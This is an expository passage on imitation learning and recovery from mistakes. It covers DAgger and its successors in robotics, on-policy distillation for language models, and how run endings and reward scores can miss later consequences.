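Kutasov and colleagues had to guess which stories and advice would help Claude in situations its training left out. Another approach is to let a learner act, see which situations it gets into, and collect training data there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works like this:

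1. An expert does the task, and a policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For each state the policy reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. These new pairs join the old ones, and the next policy trains on all of them.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A policy that only copied a human player kept falling, and training it on more of the player's laps did not help, because most of the laps were very similar. A policy trained with DAgger, which added about a lap of data per round, no longer fell off after 15 rounds.

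In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the program never got into. DAgger's later rounds included those positions and the expert's way out of them.

### The guarantee and its condition

DAgger's guarantee starts from a bound on how much worse a policy does than the expert:

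extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

T is the number of steps. ε is the chance that the policy and the expert choose different actions, measured in the states the policy itself reaches rather than in the expert's states, as it was in the earlier bound for behaviour cloning. The quantity u, which Foster and colleagues call recoverability, is the largest loss in performance that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over.

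To see why the bound holds, suppose the policy takes the first few steps of a task and the expert takes the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. Handing over all T steps one by one therefore adds at most u × T × ε.

In the earlier example, with 100 steps and an ε of 0.01, if the expert can always recover from a mistake with two bad steps, u is 2 and the extra cost is at most 2. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is also 100, which guarantees nothing.

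The rounds of training are meant to make ε small, which is hard because each new policy reaches somewhat different states from the last. Ross and colleagues prove that if each policy is trained on all the states collected so far, then after enough rounds at least one of the policies does nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy does on the whole collection. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u × T.

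The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. If the expert relies on something the policy's camera can't show, even the best policy will disagree with the expert fairly often, so ε stays large.

### Cheaper corrections

Step 3 is awkward for people because they have to say how they would steer while watching a car that doesn't respond. In some versions of DAgger, control switches at random between the person and the policy, which can feel like a lag in the controls.

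In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the policy drive until a person judges that the car is in danger. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the stretches the person drives are added to the training data. The researchers compared methods on weaving between parked cars. Each method started from the same cloned policy and added about 2,000 actions per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, possibly because the apparent lag made the drivers' labels worse. But HG-DAgger needs a person who can spot danger and react in time.

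Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions, as Zhang and colleagues did, produces examples of corrections without putting the policy in control. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) add a method for choosing the noise. They train a policy on the demonstrations so far, measure how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and add noise distributed like those differences, scaled to the error they expect the finished policy to make. The demonstrator then has to correct roughly the mistakes the robot will make.

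On a simulated humanoid, this noise lowered the demonstrator's total reward by only 5% during data collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. That difference matters because a bad policy can damage a real robot. Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to reach an object in clutter, and the robot performed 62% better on average than with plain cloning.

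### Backing out before trying again

In HG-DAgger, the person corrects the robot however they think best, usually by continuing the task. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RaC* that backing out and trying again is easier for a robot to learn. A robot can start hanging a shirt from many positions, but the hanger has to enter the collar in just the right place, so returning to a good starting position takes less precision than rescuing a bad attempt. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show anyone backing out and retrying. In a sample from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes contained a recovery.

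RaC begins with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. An operator with virtual-reality controllers watches it work and takes over when failure seems imminent. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task. The episode ends there, even if several parts remain. A heat map on the screen shows the operator where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The operator's actions and any runs the policy completes unaided join the training data, and the next round starts with a retrained policy.

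Hu and colleagues tested this with two real robot arms on three tasks: hanging a shirt, snapping an airtight lid onto a container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. A fourth task, assembling blocks, was simulated. They compared the shirt results with two earlier systems that learned from ordinary demonstrations:

| System | Robot data on shirts | Shirts hung successfully |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
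| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours | about 64% |

The comparison is rough. The robots differed, the 89 hours are based on an assumed one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues estimated GR-3's success rate from a diagram. RaC's figure comes from 60 attempts, too few to show that it beats 75%. The budget of human data also excluded the policy's unaided successes. In a fairer test against ordinary demonstrations on the researchers' own robot, RaC was at least twice as efficient with data. A twofold saving is thus better supported than the tenfold one in the paper's abstract.

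Policies from later rounds made more recoveries in their successful runs and also succeeded more often, with success rate rising roughly linearly with recoveries. Retrying could well explain this. If each attempt works half the time and the robot can always get back to the start, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. But a robot that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from retrying. Later rounds also had more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show how much the recoveries contributed to the higher success rate.

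Comparing the intervention rules gives somewhat better evidence. On the simulated task, operators without the rule about backing out recorded 3 to 10 frames of pressing on for every frame of recovery, compared with 1 or 2 under RaC. HG-DAgger-style training, which had neither that rule nor the rule ending the episode after each intervention, did consistently worse than RaC on the real tasks. Some of that gap comes from ending the episode, which helped even without the rule about backing out.

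### Recoveries without more human help

All these methods take up an operator's time. *RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for recoveries in the policy's own behaviour. When the arm slows down with its gripper engaged, a sign that it is handling something, the software samples several possible continuations from the policy. A second network, trained on the demonstrations, estimates how well the demonstrations cover each action. Each continuation gets one score for how far its first part departs from the demonstrations and another for how well its second part returns to them. RESample keeps the continuation whose lower score is highest, which rules out those that never go wrong or never recover.

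With at most 20% more data, Diffusion Policy's average success rate on the LIBERO tasks rose from 77.0% to 89.0%. On four real tasks, it rose from 40.0% to 56.3%. π0, a much larger policy, had less room to improve on LIBERO and rose only from 90.9% to 92.9%. The method can only find recoveries that the policy already sometimes makes by chance.

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, train a robot to search for ways to recover. They train a world model and a reward model on demonstrations and the robot's own runs. The reward model gives higher scores to states that resemble the expert's. Before each action, the system takes the policy's plan for the next eight steps, tries many small changes to it in the world model, and carries out the first step of the best version. The policy periodically trains on the improved actions, much as in DAgger but with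 the search as the expert.

On 12 simulated tasks, SAILOR did better than Diffusion Policy trained on the same demonstrations. Giving Diffusion Policy 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations did not close the gap, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. SAILOR uses practice runs in place of human corrections. These runs are easy to do in a simulator, but on a real robot they take time and can cause damage. Its world model also has to predict failures correctly, which many video models do badly.

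### Knowing when to recover

Current robot policies still recover from few of their mistakes. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, trained four policies on 100 demonstrations per task with a cheap robot arm and ran each 80 times. When something went wrong, π0.5 got back on track 31% of the time, Wall-X 21%, ACT 6% and SmolVLA 3%. SmolVLA, like π0.5 and Wall-X, started from a network pretrained on images and text, so such pretraining does not ensure recovery.

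In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected recovery data based on a policy's own failures. They ran the policy 100 times and measured how far out of position the gripper or object was when each stage failed. They then created new failures with similar errors, and a planning program or a human operator demonstrated a short correction for each. On seven hard two-armed tasks in simulation, π0's success rate rose from 39.6% to 60.7%. The comparison policy was trained on the same number of extra recordings, but of ordinary actions.

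CARE also adds a monitor, which uses the camera images to check the positions of the gripper and objects and signals the policy when to correct its actions. To measure the monitor's effect separately, the researchers started robots in the middle of a failure and gave every policy the same recovery data. The table shows the percentage of failures each policy recovered from, first without the monitor and then with it.

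| Policy | Simple failures, such as a missed grasp | Complex failures, such as a dropped or tipped object |
|---|---|---|
| RDT-1B | 21.8 → 25.2 | 2.6 → 6.0 |
| π0-FAST | 24.4 → 32.6 | 4.6 → 10.8 |
| π0 | 38.8 → 57.2 | 15.8 → 21.2 |

Even with 50 demonstrations of each type of recovery, the policies failed to recover most of the time. π0 could carry out many more of the simple recoveries when the monitor prompted it, much as "Wait" helped language models correct themselves. All three policies mostly failed to recover from the complex failures, with or without the monitor.

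Some failures may come more from slow reactions than from missing data. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) leaves π0.5's parameters unchanged and adds a small network that predicts how the camera's view should change. If the real view keeps differing from the prediction, the software discards the rest of the current action chunk and guides the next one back on course. Across 50 simulated tasks, success rose from 65.4% to 73.1%. Using shorter chunks alone raised it to 69.4% with about the same computing time, so roughly half of the gain came from looking at the camera more often.

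### Practice for language models

For a language model, another model can play the expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common loss at each point, summed over all possible next tokens v, is:

loss = Σ S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

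S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v after the text the student has written. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from the teacher's answers, which contain the teacher's mistakes rather than the student's. Here, as in DAgger, the labels cover the states the learner reaches.

Suppose the student has wrongly written that 5 × 16 is 96. The student then gives a 1% chance to "Wait" and 99% to carrying on, while the teacher gives 60% to "Wait" and 40% to carrying on. The loss is about 0.86, and training makes the student more likely to say "Wait". But if the teacher also gives "Wait" only 1%, the loss is zero and the student learns nothing about correcting itself.

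The teacher therefore has to know how to recover from the student's mistakes, as in DAgger. It may not know how, because it reads the student's text as if it had written it, and Tsui found that non-reasoning models often fail to correct errors in text they treat as their own. A reasoning model should usually make a better teacher for this purpose.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each run, not a teacher, but it can reinforce a recovery only if one happens during training. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in a fifth of its runs and recovers from it one time in 50. Only one run in 250 then contains a recovery, and a batch of eight attempts at a task has about a 3% chance of including one. But every batch that mixes clean runs with failed ones trains the agent to avoid the mistake. Its success rate can therefore rise a lot without the agent getting any better at recovering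 from the mistake.

Robot developers get round this by combining practice with human help. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a 2026 paper on shop robots, uses a method called RECAP, in which a robot practises by itself and an operator steps in only when it goes wrong. A second network learns from all the runs, demonstrations and corrections to predict from each camera view how well the run will turn out. The policy can then train on both good and bad actions, each labelled by whether it did better than expected. The labels could help with a problem Xu and colleagues encountered, in which a policy trained on failed movements may start to repeat them.

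To find out whether practice improves recovery itself, researchers have to put a model in the same bad situation before and after training. Tsui did this with planted errors, but the trained model had copied another model's corrections instead of practising on its own mistakes. Jain and colleagues returned to points in failed robot runs where success was still possible and let SAILOR take over. It completed the tasks in the examples they show, but these illustrations don't establish how often it succeeds. For an equivalent test of a language agent, researchers could save its files and history just after a mistake, then restart it from that point before and after reinforcement learning.

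### After the run ends

Each of these methods covers the states that a learner reaches before its run ends, and the developers choose where a run ends. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, so the policy never had to deal with having fallen. RaC's episodes stop after each correction. *LEAF* (2026), a test of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, ends a learned policy's attempt if the arm stays still for five seconds, so a robot that waited for a burnt pan to soak would be stopped before it could scrub it.

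Reinforcement learning also ignores differences that the score doesn't capture. If the grader only checks that a shirt is on the rack, a shirt caught by the edge of its collar gets the same score as one that hangs securely. The score can also miss harm done before the task is finished. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot can behave unsafely on the way to a nominal success.

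Expert labels are better in one respect. A person who knows that shirts slip will hang them securely, and a policy that copies the person benefits from that knowledge without seeing a shirt fall, though it still has no example of what to do with a shirt on the floor.

Hu and colleagues compared longer and shorter episodes and found that the shorter ones worked better, but the longer ones only continued to later parts of the same task. The robot experiments above measure success during a run or when it ends, not at different times afterwards. The claim that this kind of training neglects later consequences is therefore inferred from how the methods work, since these studies did not measure the effect.

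Benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench and Vending-Bench make agents deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions, but the studies used them only for testing. Developers could train agents on similar tasks and make a coding agent's score for one feature depend partly on how well the next three go.

Longer runs alone may not be enough. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, and with a typical factor of 0.99 per step, a consequence 500 steps away carries about 0.7% of its full weight. SAILOR uses a network to estimate the value of what happens after its eight-step plans, but that network also learns from runs that end. A check at the end of a run can catch some causes of later trouble, such as a temporary key an agent left in a folder, if someone thought to look for it, but it is much harder to score an email that will mislead a customer next week.
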